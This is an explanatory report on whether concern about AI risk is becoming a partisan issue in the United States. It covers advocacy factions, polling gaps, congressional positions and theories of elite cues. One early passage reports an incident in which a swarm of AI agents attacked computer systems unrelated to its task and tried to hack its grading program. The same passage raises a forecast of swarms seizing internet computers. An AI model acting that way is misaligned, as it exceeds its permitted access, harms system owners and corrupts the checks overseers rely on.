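# Partisan polarization and backlash over AI safety advocacy

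## What are AI safety advocates asking for, and what makes an issue partisan?

AI safety advocates are people and groups who press for action against severe harms from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. They focus mostly on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. For about two decades, only a few researchers, writers and donors worried about these harms. Politicians took up the issue after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI, President Donald Trump revoked it, and by 2026 rival political committees were spending tens of millions of dollars on elections.

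Only governments can deliver much of what AI safety advocates want. In the United States, a bill usually needs votes from both parties to pass the Senate, and a policy identified with only one party may not outlast that party's next election defeat. So it matters whether concern about AI is becoming a party position, who is working to make it one, and how much the advocates themselves have contributed to the shift.

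### The harms they fear

More than 100 independent experts wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment that grew out of an intergovernmental AI Safety Summit. The report sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers scams, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from invented facts and faulty code to loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks come from wide deployment and include job losses and people relying on AI so heavily that their own judgment weakens.

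The experts acknowledge that the evidence behind these fears is uneven. AI-assisted fraud is well documented. The evidence on weapons is more indirect. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. Loss of control was still a forecast, and the experts judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for it, though their evidence stops at December 2025.

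By the following September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thought the margin had become thin. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) cites an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program that graded its work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could seize a large part of the internet's computers. This is a prediction by one well-informed person who runs an AI company, but it gives a fair idea of what "severe" means in this debate.

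### From incident reports to a ban

Among the milder demands of AI safety advocates is that companies disclose more. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, described a House bill that would require developers of advanced AI to follow transparency rules, report incidents and undergo outside audits. The case for incident reporting is that regulators cannot assess risks they don't know about. None of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September 2026.

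Many organized groups want more than disclosure. On September 16, 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and more than a dozen other groups sent a letter to the Senate (ARI, 2026). They wanted the government, rather than companies, to set binding safety standards, and they wanted mandatory independent evaluation of advanced models. They also opposed federal preemption, which would stop states from making or enforcing their own AI laws, where it would replace strong state laws with weaker national ones. The signers included Public Citizen, a consumer group usually found on the left, and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group.

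Some members of Congress would go further and let the government stop a release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and give the government power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing any advanced model.

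Amodei instead asks for what he calls pacing, in which companies keep training models but improve them more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, companies in democracies would agree on limits, and governments would then try to bring in authoritarian states. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned this into principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the work of building their successors. He still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable.

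Others want that pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called in an open letter for a halt of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. PauseAI, a network of local groups that a Dutch entrepreneur founded the same year, took up the idea. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* compares PauseAI with two groups that use different methods. ControlAI lobbies politicians and has persuaded British members of parliament to sign a statement on extinction risk, while Stop AI blocks office doors and invites arrest. PauseAI's supporters object when journalists call them anti-AI, and many describe themselves as techno-optimists.

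The strictest demand is for prohibition. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence (AI that would far outperform people) until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and strong public support for it. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* listed Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and the former Democratic national security official Susan Rice among the signers. The institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures.

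The same institute also signed the much milder letter to the Senate. Most advocates who call for audits are not calling for a stop to AI, but critics have reason to suspect that some of them see audits as a first step toward one.

### The camps

There is no official classification of the factions. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts six in American politics, including "pragmatists" who shape the text of bills and stay out of campaigns. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) describes two hostile camps and a cautious middle. The divisions below draw on both.

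Safety advocates trace their origins to a 1990s internet mailing list and to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was at first enthusiastic about superhuman AI and now wants to shut down its development. Their ideas also come from effective altruism, a philanthropic and intellectual movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. The movement's largest funder, now called Coefficient Giving, has put more than $530 million into reducing risks from advanced AI, according to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*. (Justen discloses that Coefficient Giving also funds his employer.) Safety advocates often disagree with each other, especially about whether Anthropic is a careful company that can set an example and raise the alarm, or one more firm racing to build the technology it warns about.

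Critics of AI's present harms formed a separate camp in the mid-2010s, around research on racial bias in facial recognition and in software used for prison sentencing. Timnit Gebru, who studied bias at Google until 2020, is a leading figure. Schneier, in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, distinguished people concerned with far-future risks from people alarmed by what chatbots and deepfakes do now. Both groups want rules for the industry, so they can look like allies, but Justen observes that the typical safety advocate likes technology, while the critics around Gebru and their allies on the left tend to despise AI products.

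Populists care most about who holds power. In Gage's account, left-wing populists object to who controls AI, not to the technology itself, and get some of their money from teachers' unions and Democratic donors. Those on the right, according to The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, fear lost jobs, an unaccountable elite, and damage to families and children. They favor limits on minors' access to chatbots and on building data centers, the large computing sites that AI runs on. In July 2025 both wings opposed a plan to punish states that regulate AI. Bannon and the Republican senator Josh Hawley sided with the progressives Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, and the Senate rejected the plan 99–1.

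Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible and oppose most rules that would slow it. They overlap heavily with the tech right, meaning the investors, founders and officials allied with Trump who favor light regulation, such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI adviser. They argue that delay will let people die whom better medicine would have saved, that safety rules could give governments frightening powers, and that rules only rich companies can afford to follow protect those companies from smaller rivals. They usually direct this last criticism at Anthropic, which took early investment from major donors to AI safety. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Sacks blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative view of AI. "Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for someone who thinks AI may cause human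 extinction, and opponents also apply it to people with much milder views.

AI companies take different positions on safety regulation. According to eNCA, Google, Microsoft and Amazon talk about safety while quietly working to keep regulation light. By Gage's count, Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit in the main pro-safety political network of 2026, though it also competes at the front of the race it wants to slow. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry police itself. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, reportedly once organized a reading group for LessWrong, the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, but in the 2026 campaign he and Anna Brockman put $25 million into the tech right's network.

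Trump's administration is also hard to classify. It has generally sided with the accelerationists, but Mascellino reported in September 2026 that Trump and six AI firms had signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Slogans are a poor guide to which side someone is on. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) compared "AI safety" to "election integrity", a phrase that everyone endorses but each speaker defines differently. Justen notes that safety advocates also use "Beat China" to argue for strict limits on chip exports, while the tech right uses it to argue for selling the chips.

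### When a dispute becomes partisan

An issue is partisan to the extent that knowing someone's party lets you guess their position. People can disagree bitterly about an issue without dividing by party. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) describes fights over data centers within both parties in August 2026. New York's Democratic governor had ordered a one-year pause on data centers, and a progressive state senator was campaigning to extend it. Activists with roots in the conservative Tea Party movement were also protesting against data centers, which annoyed people around Trump.

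Political scientists distinguish issue polarization from party sorting. Issue polarization is growing distance between the parties' positions on an issue, among politicians or voters. Party sorting occurs when people's positions come to match their party's, even if overall opinion does not move. In an invented example of how sorting can produce polarization, 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans consider a rule that would require safety tests before a company releases a powerful AI model.

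| Year | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor | All voters in favor | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| 2 | 70% | 50% | 60% | 20 points |
| 3 | 80% | 40% | 60% | 40 points |

A newspaper that printed only the total would report the same number three years in a row, but a Republican legislator would notice a large change because most Republican voters now oppose the rule.

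Two different explanations fit these figures. Perhaps 20 Democrats came to favor the rule while 20 Republicans turned against it, in which case party may have shaped opinion about AI. Or perhaps nobody changed their mind about the rule, but 20 Republicans who favored it became Democrats and 20 Democrats who opposed it became Republicans. In that case, opinion about AI, or something that goes with it, may have shaped party affiliation. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations using separate surveys of different people, so they have to interview the same people more than once.

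The gap alone doesn't show whether most people support the rule, either. If Democrats had stayed at 60% while Republicans fell to 20%, the gap would also be 40 points, but overall support would have fallen to 40%, and the rule would have lost its majority. Anyone who says that AI safety "has polarized" ought to give both the gap and the overall level of support.

Division among politicians has to be measured separately from division among voters, using votes, bill sponsorship and public statements. If every Democratic senator had voted for the rule in year 1 and every Republican against it, the gap in the Senate would have been 100 points while the gap among voters was zero. The actual Congress has not split so neatly by party. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, described three proposals from mid-September 2026. Sanders wanted a ban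 on superintelligence, Hawley had a safety bill, and Kennedy, another Republican, was about to introduce a bill for an AI "kill switch". The 99–1 vote of 2025 also shows agreement among senators on one question, but it is little evidence of what voters think.

Salience is how much attention and weight people give an issue, and it can rise or fall without anyone changing position. Polling released alongside the superintelligence statement found that 30% of US adults thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that it was safe and controllable. Those figures measure positions, and a person who holds one of them may still choose a candidate based on grocery prices. A legislator who knows this can ignore the 64% at fairly little political risk.

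### Three tests for backlash

Backlash means opposition caused by a movement's actions or successes, as distinct from opposition that would have arisen anyway. That makes it a claim about causes, though people often use the word for any loud disagreement. It needs to pass three tests:

- **Timing:** the opposition followed the advocates' action.
- **Citation:** the opponents cited that action as a reason.
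- **Counterfactual:** the opposition would probably not have arisen otherwise.

Justen describes two reactions to the extinction warnings of 2023 as a backlash, one from critics focused on AI's present harms and one from accelerationists. The critics had been attacking the industry since the mid-2010s, so their general hostility to AI companies came too early to be a backlash against the warnings. Their narrower complaint, that speculative dangers were drawing attention away from real ones, passes all three tests, since without the warnings there would have been little to complain about. The accelerationists are harder to classify. Justen dates their movement's appearance online to late 2022, some months before the pause letter, so the letter cannot have created the movement, though it may well have brought in recruits.

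The counterfactual test is the hardest to apply. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering after one of its executives warned about AI's risks. His accusation meets the timing and citation tests, but people who oppose regulation in general, and whose fortunes depend on AI, had reason to fight AI rules whoever proposed them. Comparisons would give better evidence, for example whether the same people fought rules on other technologies, or whether similar opposition arose in places where safety advocates had done nothing. The answer will often be a matter of degree, because an action can make opposition larger, earlier or angrier without having created it. Opponents' stated reasons are weak evidence of what caused their opposition, since blaming an unpopular enemy is useful to them whether or not that enemy provoked anything.

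## Are voters and politicians divided by party over AI risk?

By the summer of 2026, a member of Congress's party was a fairly good guide to whether that member would praise AI or criticize it. A voter's party was almost no guide to whether that voter worried about it. On several other questions, though, Democratic and Republican voters do differ, sometimes by more than 20 points, so it is easy to find a poll that makes AI look bipartisan and nearly as easy to find one that makes it look partisan. (All of these polls came before Trump's campaign of September 2026 to brand AI fears a "hoax".)

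### Worry

For several years Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) gives the answers of 5,023 adults in June 2025. Among Republicans, 50% were more concerned than excited, and among Democrats 51%. (Pew counts independents with the party they lean toward.)

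In 2023 Republicans were clearly more worried than Democrats, by about 59% to 46%. Over the next two years Republicans became calmer and Democrats more worried, so the tie in the 2025 survey may only reflect the moment when their levels of concern crossed. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited in June 2026, only two points more than a year earlier. However, the total can stay steady while the parties move in opposite directions.

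The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides better evidence on 2026. The center, which is at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, most of them the same people. In the spring, 45% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans expected AI's impact on the country over the next ten years to be negative. By summer the figures were 41% and 36%. Each survey included roughly 500 to 650 people from each party, so each percentage has a margin of error of five or six points. The parties may not actually differ, and the surveys show no sign of a growing gap.

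*Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) reported that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed AI would threaten the future of humanity, the worry closest to that of AI safety advocates. The figures come from a national poll from April 2025 by political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst.

### Rules, trust and blame

Democrats and Republicans differ more when pollsters ask about regulation. In *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center's announcement of its spring survey results, 65% of adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. A research analyst at the center described the demand for regulation as "not a partisan issue", and majorities of both parties did hold this view, but the 24-point gap between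 them is sizable.

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults, also found that Democrats had less confidence than Republicans in both the government's ability to regulate AI and the companies that make it. Here are some of the questions from these polls, in order of the size of the partisan gap.

| Position | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
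|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| AI will threaten the future of humanity | Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | 60% | 53% | 7 |
| Government should strictly regulate AI | Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | 66% | 54% | 12 |
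| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 65% | 53% | 12 |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| AI's impact on jobs will be negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| AI's impact on the environment will be negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 58% | 37% | 21 |
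| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |

The question with the widest gap lets people grade the current government, which in 2026 was Trump's. A Democrat can answer "too little" because she wants more rules, because she dislikes Trump, or both. The Massachusetts question doesn't mention anyone's record, and its gap is about half as large, although the two polls were more than a year apart and differ in other ways. Eichen and colleagues report that party had no significant effect on support for regulation once they adjusted for ideology, race, education, gender, income and age. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because ideology and party overlap so heavily in the United States that adjusting for ideology removes much of what party could have explained.

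Trust in government is the attitude toward AI that depends most clearly on which party holds the White House. In 2024, under Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under Trump, the Republican figure had fallen to 61% and the Democratic figure had risen to 74%. In March 2025, a Pew survey of 3,605 adults with slightly different wording had already found that 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI well. More Democrats (54%) trusted the European Union to do so. Voters who distrust the government on AI may therefore still support AI rules, and in 2026 they were somewhat more likely to be Democrats who wanted stricter ones.

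Party differences in attitudes to AI companies also grew. In 2024, Pew found no meaningful party difference in confidence in them. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, a ranking of corporate reputations that Axios (2026) published in May, OpenAI's score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from 1 point in 2024. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Anthropic's gap was 1 point. In a public fight with the Trump administration, the company had refused to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. This suggests that many people judge an AI company partly by its relationship with Trump, but the evidence is thin because Anthropic is the only exception among a handful of companies.

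The same poll contains the best evidence that voters have begun to divide by party. In it, 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. If that difference continued for several years, it could add up to a large gap.

The gap between the parties in expectations of harm varies by subject. On privacy and children's online safety, the Annenberg surveys show gaps of only nine points, and majorities of both parties expect AI to make things worse. The gap is more than twice as large on the environment, an issue the parties fought over long before surveys asked about AI. Employed Democrats were also more likely than employed Republicans to be somewhat or very worried about losing their own work or hours to AI (50% versus 32%).

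Opposition to building new data centers nearby rose in both parties between spring and summer 2026, from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. The center questioned mostly the same people both times and used the party affiliation they had given in an earlier survey, so party switching can't explain the rise. Many Republicans changed their minds within four months, moving away from their president's policy.

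### Slowing down, and China

Republicans disagree about whether the country should go slower on AI. Politico's *Poll* (2026), published in May, compared 2024 Trump voters who identify with his MAGA movement with those who don't. Among the non-MAGA voters, 54% prioritized making AI safe and well regulated, even if China then developed it faster. MAGA voters split evenly, with 42% for safety and 42% for developing AI as fast as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. Yet only 13% of all Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI, and about three in four wanted either strict rules or broad principles that companies would work out for themselves.

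A Fox News poll five months earlier had found a much more lopsided split. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that 8 in 10 registered voters preferred a careful approach that would manage AI's risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Majorities in every group favored caution. The two polls covered different populations, which accounts for some of the difference. Wording probably accounts for more, because Politico's question included the drawback that caution would let China move faster, while the Fox News question attached no drawback to caution.

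Naming Trump in a question may also affect the answers. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026), a May survey of 750 Republican voters for a group that campaigns for AI rules, 77% favored "President Trump negotiating" an agreement with China. When Fox News (2026) asked voters that same month whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently, six in ten Democrats chose coordination and six in ten Republicans chose independence. In the ARI poll, 81% of Republican voters would let the government delay the release of an AI system that national security experts had found to pose a serious cyber or biological threat. The question presented the danger as established, so it measures what Republicans would want if they were already convinced of it.

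An experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, avoids some of these problems. In December 2025, the researchers showed people in seven countries pairs of imaginary regulations and recorded which they chose. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether government or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international, so the researchers could calculate how much each feature changed people's choices. Across all seven countries, people chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones. The preference was among the strongest in the United States, which supplied 2,012 of the 14,239 participants.

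Left-right ideology made no difference to these preferences. That finding pools all seven countries and concerns ideology rather than party, so it doesn't show that American Democrats and Republicans agree. For example, Americans on average had no clear preference between national and international rules, but the Fox News result suggests that opposite preferences in the two parties could be averaging out.

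### Congress

In June 2026 Anusha Mathur, an editor at the news outlet NOTUS, tried to classify the members of Congress by their public statements and the bills they had proposed. She found enough material for 256 of them, a little under half, though the party totals in her article (134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents) add up to 255. She rated nearly 70% of the Republicans as generally positive toward AI and fewer than 15% as critical. She rated nearly 60% of the Democrats as critical and fewer than 15% as positive. The rest were "mixed".

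The labels are rough. Mathur usually classified members as critical if they had sponsored AI safeguards or made skeptical remarks, and as positive if they had called for deregulation to advance AI. Mathur labeled the Democratic senator Ron Wyden critical partly because he warned that, without new rules, the executive branch could use AI to violate people's privacy, and the Republican senator Mike Lee positive partly because he wanted faster permits for AI infrastructure. We can't infer from these positions what either senator thinks about AI-assisted weapons or loss of control, and a senator could consistently want both faster permits and mandatory safety tests. The count is better evidence about attitudes to the industry and its regulation than about attitudes to AI risk.

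Mathur acknowledges that the method was "inherently subjective" and emailed every member to ask whether the label was right. Ten members gave interviews and 38 more sent statements. The offices of Democrats labeled "critical" sent anxious messages and made anxious calls, and about a dozen of those Democrats moved to "mixed". Representative Dave Min of California had told a roundtable that he feared "a revolution on our hands" if politicians failed to deal with AI's effects. When NOTUS asked about his label, he sent a statement that began with AI's "tremendous innovation" and then discussed safety and jobs. Only one Republican office requested a change, from "mixed" to very positive.

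Without those dozen moves, about 68% of the classified Democrats would have been critical, and the two parties would have been near mirror images. But even in the revised figures, the parties differ by at least 50 points in the share of members who are positive about AI, a gap far too wide for a few disputed labels to explain. The moves show that many Democrats dislike looking anti-AI. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, pointed NOTUS to the large sums the AI industry was spending on the election.

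Members of both parties still vote together on some specific measures. Besides the Senate's 99–1 vote on state AI laws, the House voted 409–2 to pass the Take It Down Act, which targets nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones. None of the Republicans Mathur interviewed opposed all regulation, though Representative Tom McClintock came close, saying, "The less government is involved in this, the better."

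Most of the mismatch between politicians and voters is on the Republican side. In the summer Annenberg survey, 22% of Republican voters expected AI's impact on the country to be positive and 36% expected it to be negative, whereas positive Republican members of Congress outnumbered critical ones by more than four to one. Democratic voters were 15% positive and 41% negative, fairly close to Democrats in Congress. Voters' forecasts aren't strictly comparable to politicians' records, so the exact numbers don't deserve much weight, but the Republican gap is too large to dismiss for that reason.

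Social position could explain a little of it. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs, like most members of Congress, preferred safety over innovation less strongly than others did. But these people also preferred government authority over company self-regulation more strongly, which is the opposite of what most congressional Republicans want.

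Another possibility is that many voters don't know or care where the parties stand. When Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters in April which party would handle AI better, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. Annenberg's spring survey asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have done better or worse than Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 24% answered "about the same", more than on any other issue. Even so, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Harris would have done better. Annenberg stresses that this 65-point party gap was the smallest of the eight, but its size mainly reflects the fact that the question named Trump and Harris.

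Voters don't divide consistently by party over preemption, a contentious issue in Congress. In Politico's poll, 59% of Trump voters wanted the federal government to set the rules, compared with 51% of Harris voters. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57% of Democrats favored federal leadership, compared with 47% of Republicans, and a third of all respondents weren't sure.

### Other officeholders

Politicians in other countries are also taking sides. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), which draws on speeches about AI and work in 33 parliaments, describes a new party conflict that is forming quickly but unevenly, before anyone knows what AI will do to employment.

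American local officials were less divided, at least early on. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of local policymakers in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%, with majorities of both parties in favor. The share who expected AI's overall impact up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

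The local surveys don't show that local politics is less partisan than Congress, because Congress was also less partisan about AI when they were conducted. In 2024 House leaders appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, and according to one of its members all 24 backed its 85 recommendations. The surveys ended before the split that NOTUS recorded, so they can't show whether local officials later divided in the same way.

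Republicans in state government are a better comparison because they held office at the same time as the members of Congress NOTUS classified. In 2025, 17 Republican governors publicly opposed the plan to penalize states that regulate AI. Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, introduced an AI safety bill with transparency requirements, and the White House told the state's Republicans that it categorically opposed the bill. Fiefia called it "disappointing to see an unelected federal bureaucrat discourage states" from dealing with their own problems. These are prominent cases rather than a count of state politicians, but they make it hard to attribute the congressional split to Republican ideology alone. Trump may be part of the explanation. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, told NOTUS that the president's hands-off approach had "really set things back in Congress".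 Representative Vince Fong, a Republican, called Trump's leadership on AI "critical" but did not say it had changed anyone's position.

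## How do party leaders turn a new issue into a party issue?

When politicians divide over an issue before voters do, as American politicians had over AI by the summer of 2026, voters often follow. Most people have little time for politics and no firm view on most policies, so they adopt the views of politicians they trust. An elite cue is a position taken by a politician or other prominent figure that signals to supporters what position to take. *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (Zaller, 1992) combined earlier research into a model of which voters take up such cues.

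### Hearing a message and accepting it

The model has three steps: receive, accept, sample. First, a person has to receive a message by coming across it and understanding it, which is more likely the more attention she pays to politics. Then she has to accept it. People resist messages that clash with their leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. A Republican who hasn't heard that an idea comes from Democrats has no partisan reason to reject it. Finally, when a pollster calls, the person samples, answering from whatever considerations come to mind.

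The first two steps multiply:

P(message changes her view) = P(she receives it) × P(she accepts it, having received it)

Attention raises the first probability. For messages from the other party it lowers the second, because attentive people recognize the other side's arguments.

In an invented example, voters have no view on mandatory safety tests for AI models before Democratic leaders come out in favor of them and Republican leaders come out against them.

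| Attention to politics | Receive a given message | Accept own party's message, if received | Accept other party's message, if received | Own party's message changes view | Other party's message changes view | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 12% | 10% | 2 points |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 30% | 15% | 15 points |
| High | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 54% | 9% | 45 points |

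For example, the Democrats' message that tests are necessary reaches 90 out of 100 highly attentive voters in each party, but 54 of the Democrats accept it and only 9 of the Republicans do. Out of 100 inattentive voters in each party, 12 Democrats and 10 Republicans accept it. If the three attention groups were the same size, a poll of all voters would find a gap of about 21 points between the parties. A politician who mostly meets activists and donors would see a gap closer to 45 points.

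Moderately attentive Republicans (the middle row) are the most open to the Democratic message, because inattentive Republicans rarely hear it and attentive ones hear it but reject it.

More publicity alone wouldn't do much to divide inattentive voters. If heavy news coverage raised their chance of receiving each message from 0.2 to 0.8, 48% would accept their own party's message and 40% would accept the other's, a gap of only 8 points. If they also learned which party stood behind each message, and their chance of accepting the other party's message fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the gap would be 40 points. A message that is widely publicized and clearly tied to a party, like Trump's posts about AI in September 2026, can therefore affect voters whom months of congressional argument would not.

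The best evidence for the model comes from the Vietnam War, which leaders of both parties supported at first. In 1964 the Senate authorized the use of force by 88 votes to 2. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, a reassessment of his own book, Zaller (2012) recounts that moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war over the next two years, because the message in its favor was still more prominent. Highly informed liberals turned against the war in the same period, because they were the first to pick up a new antiwar message from people they trusted. Liberals' own reasoning about the war would not obviously explain why the moderately informed first moved toward supporting it.

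Opinion on the federal budget deficit also depends on party. In 2007, under the Republican George W. Bush, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the deficit a very important problem. The reverse was true in 2011, under the Democrat Barack Obama. The best-informed voters were the most divided in both years.

All this makes the small party gaps in worry about AI hard to interpret. Perhaps voters heard their leaders and disagreed with them, or perhaps most hadn't heard them yet. A poll that sorted people by both party and attention to politics could help distinguish these explanations. If leaders had started to influence voters, the gap should appear first among people who follow politics closely.

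### Changing minds or changing parties

Zaller's model describes how opinions change, but voters can also respond to a party's new position by leaving the party. *Issue Evolution* (1989), by Edward Carmines and James Stimson, traces how this happened with race. In the 1950s many of the firmest opponents of civil rights were southern Democrats, and the parties in Congress did not differ consistently on the question. In 1958 voters elected a group of liberal northern Democrats to the Senate. In 1964 the Republican presidential nominee was Barry Goldwater, who had voted against the Civil Rights Act. Party activists moved apart, ordinary voters came to see a difference between the parties, and over many years voters' loyalties shifted to match.

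Carmines and Stimson thought that very few new issues become party issues. Most die out, and the survivors tend to be "easy" issues, which people can react to without technical knowledge. A data center near people's homes is probably an easy issue, but it's not obvious that loss of control over AI is one.

In *The Partisan Sort* (2009), Matthew Levendusky found that as Democratic and Republican politicians moved apart, voters could more easily see which views went with which party. More liberals ended up as Democrats and more conservatives as Republicans. People more often changed their ideology to fit their party than the reverse, and this sorting didn't require many voters to become extreme.

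Abortion is a partial exception. Zaller reviews studies that interviewed the same people repeatedly. In one, the correlation between party and views on abortion rose from 0.07 in 1982 to 0.22 in 1997. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.) The best-informed people again divided most, with the correlation among them rising from 0.04 to 0.36. Well-informed people who didn't care much about abortion tended to adopt their party's position. Among those who did care, some changed their position and others changed their party. Less-informed people showed no systematic change.

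Abortion also led Zaller to revise his account of where cues come from. In 1992 he thought experts passed ideas to politicians, who passed them on to the public. By 2012 he thought most cues originated with activists and interest groups. Feminists fought for a place in the Democratic Party over the resistance of union leaders and some civil rights leaders. Religious conservatives became a force in Republican presidential nominations in the 1980s, though the party had initially shown little interest in restricting abortion. Each group helped nominate candidates who shared its view, and those candidates then sent cues to everyone else in the party. So the groups that fund and staff campaigns may start this process on AI well before a party leader announces a position.

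Leaders also try to guess what voters will come to want. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy privately thought the United States had no chance of staying in Vietnam, but believed voters would throw him out if he let Vietnam fall to communism. Polls at the time did not show such a strong public commitment. Zaller concludes that leaders' cues are often partly a response to public opinion, and that his 1992 book overstated how freely leaders can shape it. A Republican leader who expected voters to turn on the AI industry would have reason to change position before they did.

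### How far supporters will follow

Republicans tend to be conservative, so their agreement with a conservative leader doesn't show whether they are following the leader or their own principles. Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, separated the two by using Trump, who had at various times taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues, such as the minimum wage. The researchers could therefore truthfully attribute either position to him. They told some people that Trump supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one, then compared both groups with people who had heard nothing about his view.

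Self-described conservatives, strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, and people who knew little about politics were among the most likely to follow him, whether he backed a liberal or a conservative policy. If principle had mattered more, the self-described conservatives should have resisted the liberal policies. Barber and Pope conclude that for many people loyalty to the group is a stronger motive than ideology.

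The readiness of less knowledgeable people to follow need not contradict Zaller's claim that attentive people divide first. Everyone in the experiment received the message, so the researchers measured only the probability that people would accept it. Outside the experiment, many people who would follow Trump on AI policy may never learn what his policy is.

The experiment has other limits. Participants did not hear a rival politician reply, Trump may command unusual loyalty, and the experiment measured what people said rather than how they would vote. Zaller cites work by the political scientist Gabriel Lenz, who found that presidents and presidential candidates can persuade supporters to adopt their positions on major issues, but that those supporters give the new opinions little weight when choosing a candidate. Lenz's result covers only a few cases over short periods. If it holds for AI,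 a large party gap in polls could appear without changing many votes.

People also follow party cues less when they know what a policy would do. In two experiments on health care, with 2,473 and 3,713 American adults, participants read a 16-paragraph news article in which ten paragraphs described the policy. The researcher varied both the policy and the parties' positions on it. The policy's content affected participants' opinions at least as much as the party cues did. Few voters read that much about any bill, so the results are better evidence of how voters could respond to detailed information than of how they usually form opinions.

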